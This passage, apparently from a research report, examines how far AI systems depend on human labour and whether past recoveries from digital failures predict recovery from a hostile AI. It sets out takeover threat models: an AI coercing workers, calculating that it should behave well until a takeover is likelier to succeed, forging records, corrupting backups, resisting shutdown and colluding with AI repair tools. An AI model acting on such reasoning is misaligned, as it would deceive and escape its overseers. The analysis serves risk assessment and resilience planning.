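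Counting interruptions overstates how much hardware has permanently failed, though, because many faults are temporary and one server can cause several interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a three-month period in which a system with 9,600 GPUs detected 38,236 explicit failures, or about four per GPU. If each failure had permanently disabled a GPU, the system would have lost its whole fleet four times over, but it spent 97% of the time on useful training. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a later run with about 32,000 GPUs in which 37 interruptions in one category came from seven servers.

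The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction, since technicians maintained all these machines. Without technicians, leaks and worn-out fans would presumably destroy more chips each year. In Meta's run, network switches or cables caused 35 interruptions, and one failed switch can cut off many working GPUs.

An AI that only had to survive could get by with very few chips. If it started with 100,000 GPUs and needed 1,000, a loss of 9% a year would take 49 years to bring it down to the minimum. Real chips would hardly follow that curve for half a century, but they are clearly not what runs out first. The computers run only as long as the shortest-lived of the things they need:

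T = min(power, cooling, network, chips)

If a data centre has two days of diesel and nobody delivers more, T is two days once the grid fails, whether the chips have a half-life of seven years or seventy. The grid might last longer, since a nuclear reactor can run for more than a year between refuellings, and dams and solar panels need no fuel. But power stations disconnect automatically when something goes wrong, and nobody would be there to restart them after a storm or a failed valve. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries would do better, but only until a part such as a cooling pump broke and nobody repaired it.

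### When AI could do without people

Self-sufficient AI would not have this problem. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in Asterisk magazine in 2026, is a debate about when it might arrive between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

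Part of their disagreement is about hands. Lee points out that a human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, whereas robots are better at things like dancing, which are hard for people but physically simple. Cotra suspects that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, in which case better AI would make them much more useful even with the same hands. The debate's moderator mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who doubts that we have the sensors to record what a hand feels, and so to train a robot on it. Robots might be able to use other sensors instead, as self-driving cars use lidar. A spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot claims to sell a hand with touch sensing over its whole surface, and to have made over 15,000 hands of various kinds, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent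 Global Market Share* (2026). The company's description of its own product doesn't show that the hand can do a mechanic's job. Lee thinks that even with bad hands, cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks if people fitted machines with bigger knobs.

He worries more about repair. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Six years before the debate, he wrote about small delivery robots that seemed to work very well and looked ready to spread everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance and thin profits are partly why. AgiBot made a similar point about itself in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), saying that building a prototype is an "entirely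 separate" challenge from setting up supply chains and long-term maintenance.

Repair matters a lot for self-sufficiency because the robots also have to repair each other. If each robot breaks once a week and another needs two days to mend it, repairs take up two-sevenths of the fleet's working time, leaving less for other work such as mining quartz.

AI systems also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee argues that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating these jobs is profitable, and that a more intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve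 by trial and error. The profit argument is stronger for chip factories than for the many obscure companies that supply them, where automation is less profitable. For those suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any job.

Lee also mentions a route that needs no humanoid robots, in which very intelligent AI might design tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. She expects this would take decades, but there is little evidence to settle the question.

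### How many robots there are

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Production is still tiny by comparison but growing fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* reports 16,000 installations for that year. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) cites the same firm's figures for 2026, when companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter alone and more than 38,000 in the first nine months.

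If companies make 50,000 robots in 2026 and double production every year, they will have made about 100 million by the end of 2036. That matches Cotra's figure of 10 years, and it is also within Lee's range if that range is counted from now. So Cotra and Lee don't disagree much about the arithmetic of growth, but Lee doubts that today's robots are good enough to count as the start of the trend.

The uses of these robots mostly support him. More than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, performances, data production and research, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). A rival firm's count, reported in WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026), puts over 70% of shipments under "industrial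 and commercial applications". The two firms may just classify shop and reception robots differently. But Counterpoint notes alongside its latest figures that humanoids in factories and warehouses are still at the proof-of-concept stage. Car makers testing humanoids typically use fewer than ten, according to DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*.

Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counts 5 million in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, and forecasts 655,000 new ones for 2026. Most stay in one place and do a narrow range of jobs. Lee expects the cheapest arrangement to remain a robot of this kind with a person to bring it parts and repair it, so a country could install millions more and still have people working in its factories.

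### How many people AI would still need

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee agrees, though nobody seems to have counted. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number over time, because a takeover looks very different if AI needs a million people than if it needs a thousand.

She thinks a mostly automated system might need only thousands of people, doing odd jobs around millions of robots. Lee thinks it would need far more because the work is spread across many places, though he isn't sure whether it would need millions or hundreds of millions. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be at the mine. Other people have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables, and no single town could house everyone the system needs.

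Some simple numbers show how much depends on the last few tasks. Let AI need 30 million people now, and let that number fall in proportion as machines take over their work:

| Share of this work that machines take over | People needed for today's amount of AI | People needed for ten times as much AI |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30 million | 300 million |
| 90% | 3 million | 30 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 3 million |
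| 99.99% | 3,000 | 30,000 |

Lee expects machines to do 95 to 99% of a typical job, which would still leave work for hundreds of thousands of people or more. To reach Cotra's figure of thousands, machines would also have to do nearly everything in the remaining 1%, which includes work in crawl spaces. The table omits Lee's point that every remote site may need at least one person, which would raise the number of people required. It also omits the possibility that a system under threat could shrink and make do with fewer people, which would favour Cotra's lower figure.

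### Keeping people at work

An AI could take over without being self-sufficient, by controlling people and keeping them at work. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still needing people for key physical tasks. In the debate, she described people wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks this would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could replace those workers, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

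People have gone on working under governments they hated. French mines, factories and railways kept running under German occupation from 1940 to 1944, often for Germany's benefit, because workers had families to feed and refusing alone was dangerous. The occupation also needed soldiers, police and many French officials, and an AI would have to find substitutes for them. But an AI might not always need force, because technicians who replace chillers seldom ask who ordered the work, and fuel companies deliver to customers who pay.

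An AI would find it harder to coerce people if it needed tens of millions of them in dozens of countries, because any large group could withhold its labour. An AI that took over one country would still need chips from others, which could refuse to sell. But the chips it already had might last for years, so an embargo would hurt it slowly. Workers would also have good reason to resist if they saw that the AI was building robots to replace them. But employees sometimes train their own replacements in return for severance pay, and an AI could offer generous terms that it never meant to keep.

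The AI needs only reasonable confidence that it can become self-sufficient later. Suppose that an attempt today has a 10% chance of success, and that a successful AI has a 50% chance of building its own supply chain before it loses control of the workers, which gives it a 5% chance overall. If it waits until robots do most of the work, those chances might rise to 30% and 90%, which gives it a 27% chance overall. Waiting is better for the AI unless it expects at least an 81% chance (1 − 0.05/0.27) that people will replace it first. The need for human labour can therefore give an AI that feels secure from replacement a strong reason to wait and behave well, but an AI that expects to be deleted next month may try anyway. Waiting doesn't protect people in the long run, because the AI is waiting for conditions in which a takeover is more likely to succeed.

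### Dependence in both directions

For now, people and AI systems depend on each other, so in Emerson's terms each has power over the other. But people can use their power safely only if they can do without the AI. The residents of the automated town could stop diesel deliveries to the data centre that runs their water works. The system would shut down after two days, and they would have no water for three weeks. If they had a crew that could take over in one day, stopping the deliveries would do them very little harm. If copies of the AI run elsewhere, it may lose less from the shutdown than the town does.

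Automation changes this balance, and the order in which it reaches different jobs makes a big difference. The times here are only illustrations:

| What AI does | How long people can do without it | How long it can do without people |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | indefinitely | days |
| Runs offices and control rooms, while people do the physical work | weeks | days |
| Does most repairs and deliveries too | days | months |
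| Runs its own supply chain as well | days | indefinitely |

The skeptics' argument is strongest in the second row, where people already depend heavily on AI but AI still depends on them as much as ever. An AI that drove people away from the power stations there would soon stop running. If Lee is right, a society could stay in this position for decades. Further automation then weakens people's position in both columns. A robot that repairs power stations leaves fewer human engineers who know how to do it, and it also removes one of the AI's reasons to need any. The need for human labour is therefore a real but temporary obstacle, because it shrinks in the societies that automate the most.

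Which jobs machines take over matters as much as how many. An AI that reads hospital scans makes patients more dependent on it without bringing it closer to running a mine. Robots that refuel generators, repair cooling pumps and assemble other robots reduce AI's dependence on people. A country could use AI widely in its hospitals and still require people to do the refuelling, repairs and assembly. This would delay self-sufficient AI and make power and chips more expensive than if robots did the work, but the workers could refuse to deliver fuel only if the hospitals had another way to read scans.

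## How societies recovered from large digital failures

Hospitals have lost access to scans and patient records without warning, and most had their systems back within hours. Skeptics cite such failures to dispute the thesis's last premise, that a society dependent on AI could not recover. Since 2017, digital failures have stopped container terminals, a fuel pipeline, airlines and hundreds of South Korean government services, and people recovered each time.

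### When a failure becomes a crisis

Let E be the endurance time for a function, meaning how long people can do without it, and R the restoration time, meaning how long it takes to bring it back. A failure becomes a crisis when

R > E

A tax office can probably stay closed for a month, but a hospital's ventilators can't stop for ten minutes. Taking a day to restore systems would therefore be disastrous at the hospital, even though it would only be a nuisance at the tax office.

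Most fallbacks are partial, but even a partial one buys time. Suppose that harm builds up in proportion to the missing part of the service, and that a fallback supplies a share f of the normal amount. People can then hold out for

E / (1 − f)

so they avoid a crisis as long as f is at least 1 − E/R. The automated town, with an endurance time of three days and a restoration time of three weeks, would need old wells to supply about 86% of its usual water (1 − 3/21). The formula is too pessimistic about water, since people stop washing cars before they stop drinking. But it is too optimistic about fallbacks that wear out, such as a crew on double shifts or a generator with two days of diesel.

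### Maersk and the copy in Ghana

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya began to spread through hacked updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It encrypted computers and displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the attackers had built no way to recover the data. Several Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence. The malware soon reached companies far from Ukraine, and a former White House official put the total damage at about $10 billion.

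The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall its entire IT infrastructure after the NotPetya attack, which cost it at least 250 million dollars. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who said that staff installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Snabe thought a rebuild of this size would normally take at least six months, according to Supply Chain Dive.

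Ten days understates how long the recovery took, though. The consultancy Deloitte, which helped with the work, describes a five-week effort to rebuild Maersk's core systems, and restarting one highly automated terminal alone took nine days.

The ships could still sail, and employees coordinated much of the business by hand, taking bookings through WhatsApp and private email accounts. Snabe said volume fell by only 20%. If that is right, the fallback supplied 80% of normal service, which by the formula above made Maersk's endurance time five times as long. Customers could also send urgent goods with other shipping lines.

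Maersk's rebuild depended on luck, as Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018. The company's network needed a directory that listed every user and machine and what each was allowed to do. Maersk had about 150 copies, which constantly updated one another, so its engineers treated them as backups for each other. NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once. The only intact copy anyone could find was in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the malware arrived. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee flew to Nigeria with a hard drive and handed it to a colleague who took it to England.

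The 150 copies gave little protection because they shared a cause of failure, which is the kind of risk the beta-factor model describes. The copy in Ghana survived only because an accident had disconnected it from the rest.

### Colonial Pipeline

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel that the American East Coast uses. On 7 May 2021, a criminal group called DarkSide encrypted some of its business computers and demanded a ransom. Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack* reports that the company halted the whole line, which can move 2.5 million barrels a day, about an hour after discovering the attack. Colonial's staff shut it down themselves in case the malware spread to the computers that control the pumps.

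Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* notes that people had run the pipeline by hand before, but many of the older workers who knew how were retiring. Colonial returned some segments to manual operation, but its executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting the computerised controls would be faster. They paid $4.4 million, most of which the Justice Department later recovered (Fortune, 2021). The decryption tool was so slow that Colonial also relied on its own backups.

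The line restarted on the evening of 12 May, after being shut for about five and a half days, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal. Drivers made the shortage worse in the meantime. Reuters' *Cyber defenses compromised ahead of hack* mentions a spike in petrol prices, panic buying and local shortages. Thousands of petrol stations ran dry, and a federal safety agency warned people not to fill plastic bags with petrol.

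Panic buying shortens endurance time even if supply falls no further. Suppose a region's depots and petrol stations hold ten days of fuel at normal sales. If drivers buy at twice the usual rate, the stock lasts five days, slightly less than the time the pipeline was shut. The fuel is then in the tanks of people who may not need it, where an ambulance service can't get at it.

The federal government responded mainly by relaxing rules. It let tanker drivers in 17 states and Washington, D.C. work longer hours and allowed the sale of petrol that didn't meet summer air-quality standards. It also gave individual companies waivers from the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. Officials could do this within days because they already had the emergency powers. These measures brought in extra fuel while the pipeline was shut and afterwards, when the depots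 were nearly empty, but they could not replace the pipeline.

### CrowdStrike and the trouble with Delta

CrowdStrike sells security software that many large organisations run on all their computers. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it sent out a routine update that contained faulty data, and Windows machines that loaded the update crashed. The company had a program to check such updates, but a bug in it let this one through. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), staff withdrew the update at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

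Withdrawing CrowdStrike's faulty update protected computers that had been off at the time. It did little for those that had already crashed, because they crashed again on restarting, and a technician typically had to repair each one in person. If a repair took 15 minutes (an invented figure), repairing 8.5 million computers would take 2.1 million hours, or a week's work for about 53,000 people. CrowdStrike's customers made the repairs in roughly a week. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the programs that report from customers' machines, were online again by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

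Hospitals were among those customers. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning American hospitals' internet services for ransomware attacks when the outage happened. Their paper, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Most recovered within six hours, but about 8% of the disruptions timed by one of the two methods lasted more than two days. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly connected to patient care, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. The method shows when a server stopped responding, but not how well doctors coped or whether anyone was harmed.

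Delta Air Lines took far longer to recover than its competitors. On the Monday after the Friday crash, it cancelled 1,160 flights, almost 30% of its schedule, while United, American and JetBlue together cancelled fewer than 200. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta did not fully return to normal until Thursday, four days after most other large airlines had nearly recovered.

Delta blamed its six days of trouble after the CrowdStrike crash on its reliance on Windows. About 60% of its most important applications, including the backups, ran on Windows, and staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*. That work doesn't explain why the trouble lasted six days. *Why Delta was hit so hard by the global IT outage* (Yamanouchi, 2024) reports that the airline had most of its Windows applications running in time for its first flight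 from Atlanta, at about 7:30 on Friday morning.

Delta's recovery was slow because of the tool that tracks where its pilots and flight attendants are and how many hours each has worked. The tool could not keep up with the changes that the shutdown had caused, and at one point more than 2,000 items were waiting for somebody to fix them. Delta had aircraft and people but struggled to match them. Some crews waited at the gate for hours for a missing colleague, reached their legal limit and went off duty. Delta then had to cancel their flights, which left aircraft and crews in the wrong cities for their next flights and made the matching even harder.

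Any operation that runs close to its capacity has a similar difficulty after a stoppage, because it has to clear the backlog while new work keeps arriving:

catch-up time = backlog / (capacity − new work)

Delta's flights that weekend were over 90% full, so at most a tenth of its seats were free. It cancelled about 7,000 flights, or roughly 1.8 days of its schedule. If every passenger on those flights had waited for a spare Delta seat, carrying them all would have taken about 16 days (1.8 × 0.9 / 0.1). Many took refunds instead, and refunds and compensation were the main reason Delta lost 380 million dollars in revenue. Its securities filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity (2024), also lists 170 million in other costs and 50 million saved on fuel, for a net cost of 500 million.

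Microsoft and CrowdStrike have both blamed Delta for its slow recovery. A lawyer for Microsoft wrote that Delta's crew-tracking system probably didn't run on Windows, and CrowdStrike maintains that Delta refused help and had flawed systems. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that a judge has allowed Delta to sue CrowdStrike for gross negligence, so a court may eventually settle the dispute. On either company's account, a bad update became a week-long failure at Delta because of something particular to Delta.

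### Amazon Web Services

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025 also lasted much longer than the fault that started it. AWS rents computers and software to other companies, and many of its services rely on a database called DynamoDB. These services find the database by looking up its address in an online directory. Three copies of one program update the directory, and AWS runs them independently so that any of them can carry on if the others fail.

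Late on 19 October, the redundancy that AWS had built in to protect its address directory contributed to the directory's failure. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one copy of the program that maintained the directory fell behind, then replaced the current list of addresses for the company's Northern Virginia data centres with a very old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, deleted that list. This left the database with no address, and the program could not repair the damage.

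Engineers found the fault in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by hand in a little over two and a half hours. They first had to get some of their own repair tools working again, because those also depended on the database. The whole disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, so more than four-fifths of it came after the original fault was fixed.

AWS spent most of that time clearing backlogs. The system that manages its physical servers has to check in with each of them every few minutes, and it couldn't do so while the database was down. When the database returned, so many servers needed checking that the checks expired before they finished and went back into the queue. New work was arriving as fast as the system could handle it, so the catch-up time in the formula above was infinite. AWS had no established procedure for this. After several attempts, engineers limited the incoming work and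 restarted parts of the system, and the queue shrank. AWS then had to send out delayed network settings for newly started virtual servers and for ones that had shut down during the outage, which created another backlog.

heise's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging service Signal went down for hours, along with many other websites and apps. Customers who kept copies of their data in other AWS regions could still use those copies, and servers already running in Virginia kept running. AWS then switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could fix it. So AWS could evidently do without that automation for a while, whereas the automated town could not run its water works without automation.

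### The fire in South Korea

On 26 September 2025, a battery caught fire while workers were moving backup batteries at the National Information Resources Service, a data centre in Daejeon that houses much of the South Korean government's computing. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours and directly damaged 96 systems. Staff shut down the rest to protect them. The government first counted 647 affected systems and later 709.

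Koreans could not use mobile identity cards or the main website for government services, and the post office had trouble with deliveries. Families struggled to book cremations. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports that officials also lost their email and used private messaging apps instead.

The South Korean government expected to need up to a month to recover the 96 systems damaged in the data centre fire (Lee, 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). It restored the most important systems first. After three weeks, half of the 709 disrupted systems were running, including 31 of the 40 in the top category (Asia Business Daily, *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*). The government restored the last three on 29 December and announced the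 full restoration the next day, 95 days after the fire.

Some of the data was never recovered. Officials had stored 858 terabytes of work files on an internal service called G-Drive, which had no backup (Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*). Parliament later approved about 392 billion won, roughly 270 million dollars, for emergency equipment, better backups and the gradual relocation of the data centre. Nobody seems to have calculated what the outage cost people outside the government.

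| Case | Cause | Reach | Fallback | Restoration time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | malware | one company's computers worldwide | bookings by hand, about 80% of normal volume | ten days for most machines, five weeks for core systems | at least $250 million |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | ransomware, then a precautionary shutdown | fuel for much of the eastern US | stocks, tanker trucks, some pumping by hand | five and a half days | $4.4 million ransom, mostly recovered; wider losses unclear |
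| CrowdStrike, 2024 | faulty update | 8.5 million Windows machines | unaffected machines, work by hand | hours for many, ten days for about 99% | $500 million at Delta alone |
| South Korea, 2025 | battery fire | 709 government systems | phone, fax, online forms | 95 days, with some data lost for good | 392 billion won for repairs and prevention |
| AWS, 2025 | software fault | services that used one AWS region | copies in other regions | 14.5 hours, longer for a few customers | AWS gave no figure |

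Skeptics are right that all five recoveries in the table succeeded, some of them surprisingly quickly. But most hospitals recovered because their restoration time (R) was short, while South Korea recovered because its endurance time (E) was long. People can wait weeks for a government form, so daily life mostly went on during the 95 days that South Korea, a rich and technically advanced country, took to recover from a fire in one data centre. If those systems had been running water pumps, the same delay would have been disastrous. The record therefore doesn't show that restoration is usually fast enough for the functions with the shortest endurance times.

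A society may also get through a failure with R greater than E without collapsing, although people die. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, some residents waited almost a year for electricity, and a George Washington University study estimated nearly 3,000 excess deaths in about five months. This was far beyond what most people would call tolerable, but the island's government and society survived with a lot of outside help.

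### What recovery relied on

The recoveries relied on some combination of an undamaged copy of the data or systems, people who could do the work by hand, help from unaffected neighbours, legal powers to relax rules, and an end to whatever had caused the failure.

A backup helps only if it is safe from whatever damaged the original. Delta's backups also ran on Windows, so the same update could crash them. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but a different system then returned bad account data and locked many customers out. According to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, none of the 96 systems that burned in Daejeon had a second set of servers ready to take over. Buying new servers could not bring back the files on G-Drive.

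Manual workarounds worked better than one might expect. South Korean immigration officers checked and typed in visitors' addresses for a few days when the online arrival form could not accept them (Ministry of Justice, *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational*, 2025). When the country's disease control agency lost its reporting system for a month, it built replacements from commercial online forms within a day. Doctors phoned or faxed their cases to local health centres, and a hotline took the most urgent reports. The improvised system counted 3,913 cases of a group of common infections, compared with 4,098 in the official records after the restoration. This suggests the stopgap missed few cases, though similar totals can't show how late the reports were.

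Faxing reports worked because doctors still knew how to diagnose measles and only the reporting system had failed. If software had also made the diagnoses for twenty years, faxing would not have helped. Colonial Pipeline's retiring workers are the clearest warning among these cases. The company could once run its pipeline by hand, but by 2021 it found that paying the ransom was quicker. The recoveries that skeptics cite depended partly on skills that people learned before the software arrived, and those skills are eventually lost if nobody practises them.

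Recovery also depended heavily on organisations whose systems still worked. Fortune (2024) reported that Southwest and Alaska Airlines, which didn't use CrowdStrike, had few cancellations, so some stranded travellers had another way home. More than 99% of the world's Windows machines didn't crash. South Korea's health officials used forms run by private companies whose data centres were unaffected. But organisations that are still working have limited spare capacity. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found that when one group of hospitals lost its computers, nearby emergency departments were disrupted too. Hospitals that run close to capacity can take few extra patients, and for the same reason Delta could not find enough empty seats to replace 7,000 flights.

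Legal powers helped recovery less than backup copies, people or neighbours did. The Colonial Pipeline waivers put more trucks on the road for longer, but they could not increase the number of drivers. Such waivers also make crashes more likely, because they allow very long shifts. A government can accept that risk for a week or two, but should be reluctant to accept it for 95 days.

Every other part of these recoveries was easier because the cause had stopped by the time most repairs began. The fire in Daejeon went out, and CrowdStrike withdrew its update. NotPetya could destroy a computer but could not detect that Maersk was rebuilding and change its methods in response. DarkSide wanted money and provided a decryption key once it was paid.

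At AWS, automatic health checks kept undoing the repairs for a few hours. They tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so they marked healthy machines as broken and took them out of service. The machines passed the next check and returned, then failed again. Engineers noticed the problem at 6:52 a.m. and solved it at 9:36 by switching off the mechanism that was removing the servers. Unlike that mechanism, a hostile AI might resist being switched off.

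## Whether past recoveries predict recovery from a hostile AI

A misaligned AI system trying to stay in place could interfere again after every repair, and at the worst moment. Past recoveries are good evidence that people could recover from this only if the backups, skilled people and unaffected neighbours that made those recoveries possible would still be available.

### A cause that responds to repairs

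People who face a hostile system have to work out that it is the cause before they can remove it. Let D be the time this takes, and let k be the factor by which the system's interference lengthens the normal restoration time, R. People avoid a crisis if

D + kR ≤ E

In most accidents k is close to 1. Suppose the automated town holds regular drills, so that its restoration time is one day, and its endurance time is still three days. If the staff need a day to identify the cause, they have two days left for a one-day repair, and the AI must more than double the repair time to cause a crisis. But the AI also manages the storage tanks. If it lets them run low beforehand, so that the town can last only two days, the staff have one day left for the repair, and any interference that lengthens it will cause a crisis.

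D can be very long when people trust the software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how people keep relying on an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. One of its examples is the UK Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials found it easier to believe that hundreds of people were stealing than that the software was faulty. A hostile AI, unlike that software, could deliberately mislead investigators by forging the records they rely on.

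A hostile AI that manages a plant's backups could also corrupt them for months before anyone needed them. Staff would then have to choose between a recent copy that may be corrupted and an old one that no longer matches the plant.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is more pessimistic about a society that has delegated nearly all its work to AI. He told AXRP (2021) that people there would have no alternative to their AI systems, and that the systems could stop anyone from reversing the change. In that case k is infinite. But he was describing billions of AI workers that together are much more powerful than people, a far more extreme case than one misaligned system at a water works.

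Skeptics can reply that human attackers also respond to defenders, and that defenders have often coped. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. To hinder the repair, they also disabled the devices that let operators control substations remotely, wiped computers, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours.

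The fight against Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers, lasted longer. Early versions checked 250 new web addresses a day for instructions, so defenders began registering the addresses before the worm's creators could. Within weeks the creators released a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, and defenders had to organise internet registries in more than 100 countries to keep up. The defenders largely stopped the creators from using the worm, but never fully removed it.

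These cases show that an opponent who adapts can still lose. But in Ukraine the attackers had to break in from outside, and the companies still had crews who could work the breakers by hand. An AI operator would start inside the plant and might have replaced the crew. It could also change its methods in minutes, while Conficker's authors needed weeks.

### When the repair tools are AI too

Like AWS's engineers, technicians who rely on AI to read logs and write fixes might find some of their repair tools unavailable. Worse, a tool might appear to work while protecting the system they were trying to remove. The METR investigators had to consider this possibility when they used one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack to analyse the agents' records.

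Technicians may also know less about the plant than their predecessors did. Christiano points out in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, but that AI may take over deployment too. In that case, nobody might ever have known how the system fitted into the plant.

So far, people have done much of the repair work when automation fails. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) used a keyword search and further screening to select 189 reports of incidents involving automation from the VOID, a collection of more than 10,000 software incident reports. People had to step in to resolve 75% of those 189 incidents. Nash also found that automation can play several roles in one incident and sometimes makes it worse.

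The 75% figure probably overstates how often automation needs help, because a fault that software corrects in seconds seldom leads to a published report. The reports also date from 2024 or earlier, so we can't tell from them how much newer AI agents could repair alone. Skilled people were available to intervene, which supports the skeptics. But if recovery depended on those people three times out of four, it would be much harder without them.

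Isolation makes AI repair tools much safer. Technicians could keep an open-weight model on a computer with no network connection, where the hostile system can't send it instructions or corrupt it. They could also use ordinary diagnostic programs that contain no AI, or a model saved years before the hostile one existed, which may have its own faults but has had no chance to coordinate with the newer model.

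Old software is hard to keep usable. Manheim notes in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that old programs often run on a new operating system only through an emulator, which leaves them dependent on the new system. Manufacturers scrapped the production lines for older hardware long ago. A water company therefore needs to store a working computer along with the software disc, and switch it on now and then.

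### Neighbours with the same model

During the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, stranded passengers could switch to airlines that didn't use the company's software. But if a town's AI turns hostile, the next town may be running a related model. The town may not know this in advance, because buyers often can't see what their suppliers have in common. Manheim gives the example of car makers that had tried to protect their supply chains, but discovered after the 2011 tsunami that all their metallic paint suppliers bought pigment from a single factory in Japan.

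Operators may shut down systems that still work as a precaution. Colonial Pipeline halted its whole line after a ransomware attack, and South Korean officials shut down hundreds of systems that a data centre fire hadn't touched. Suppose one model runs 300 of a country's 1,000 water works and turns out to be hostile at one of them. The government can shut down the other 299 copies and cause a water shortage itself, or leave them running and risk that they are hostile too.

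A government with spare crews could take a middle course and convert the water works to manual control in stages. With 30 crews that each need a week per water works, it could convert all 300 in ten weeks. This would work only if the remaining copies of the AI kept running their water works normally in the meantime, and they would have reason to act before they were replaced. The government could start with the largest cities, and the 700 other water works could send tankers. Human drivers and old diesel trucks would be useful for this because they don't depend on an AI model.

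Governments would also keep their emergency powers, since a hostile AI can't repeal them. They could recall retired operators and requisition tankers but, as with the Colonial waivers, they would still need enough people and trucks.

### Skills that fade without practice

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why the operators kept on to take over when a plant's automation fails may not be ready. They need manual skill to steady the process and diagnostic skill to find the fault. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting the target. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who only monitors the plant gradually becomes an inexperienced one. The more reliable the automation is, the less practice she gets. She also has to take over when something has gone wrong,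 which is when the job is hardest.

Bainbridge also warned that early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. Colonial Pipeline was in that position by 2021.

Research on pilots suggests that some skills survive disuse better than others. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that their ability to scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand remained strong, even among those who said they rarely practised. Cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, had weakened. Losing cognitive skills is worse when the threat is a hostile AI. A plant crew can relearn how to turn a valve fairly quickly, but operators who can't judge the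 state of the plant without its software have to rely on whatever the AI shows them.

The best-known evidence on AI comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel at the end of 2021. The tool switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the tool.

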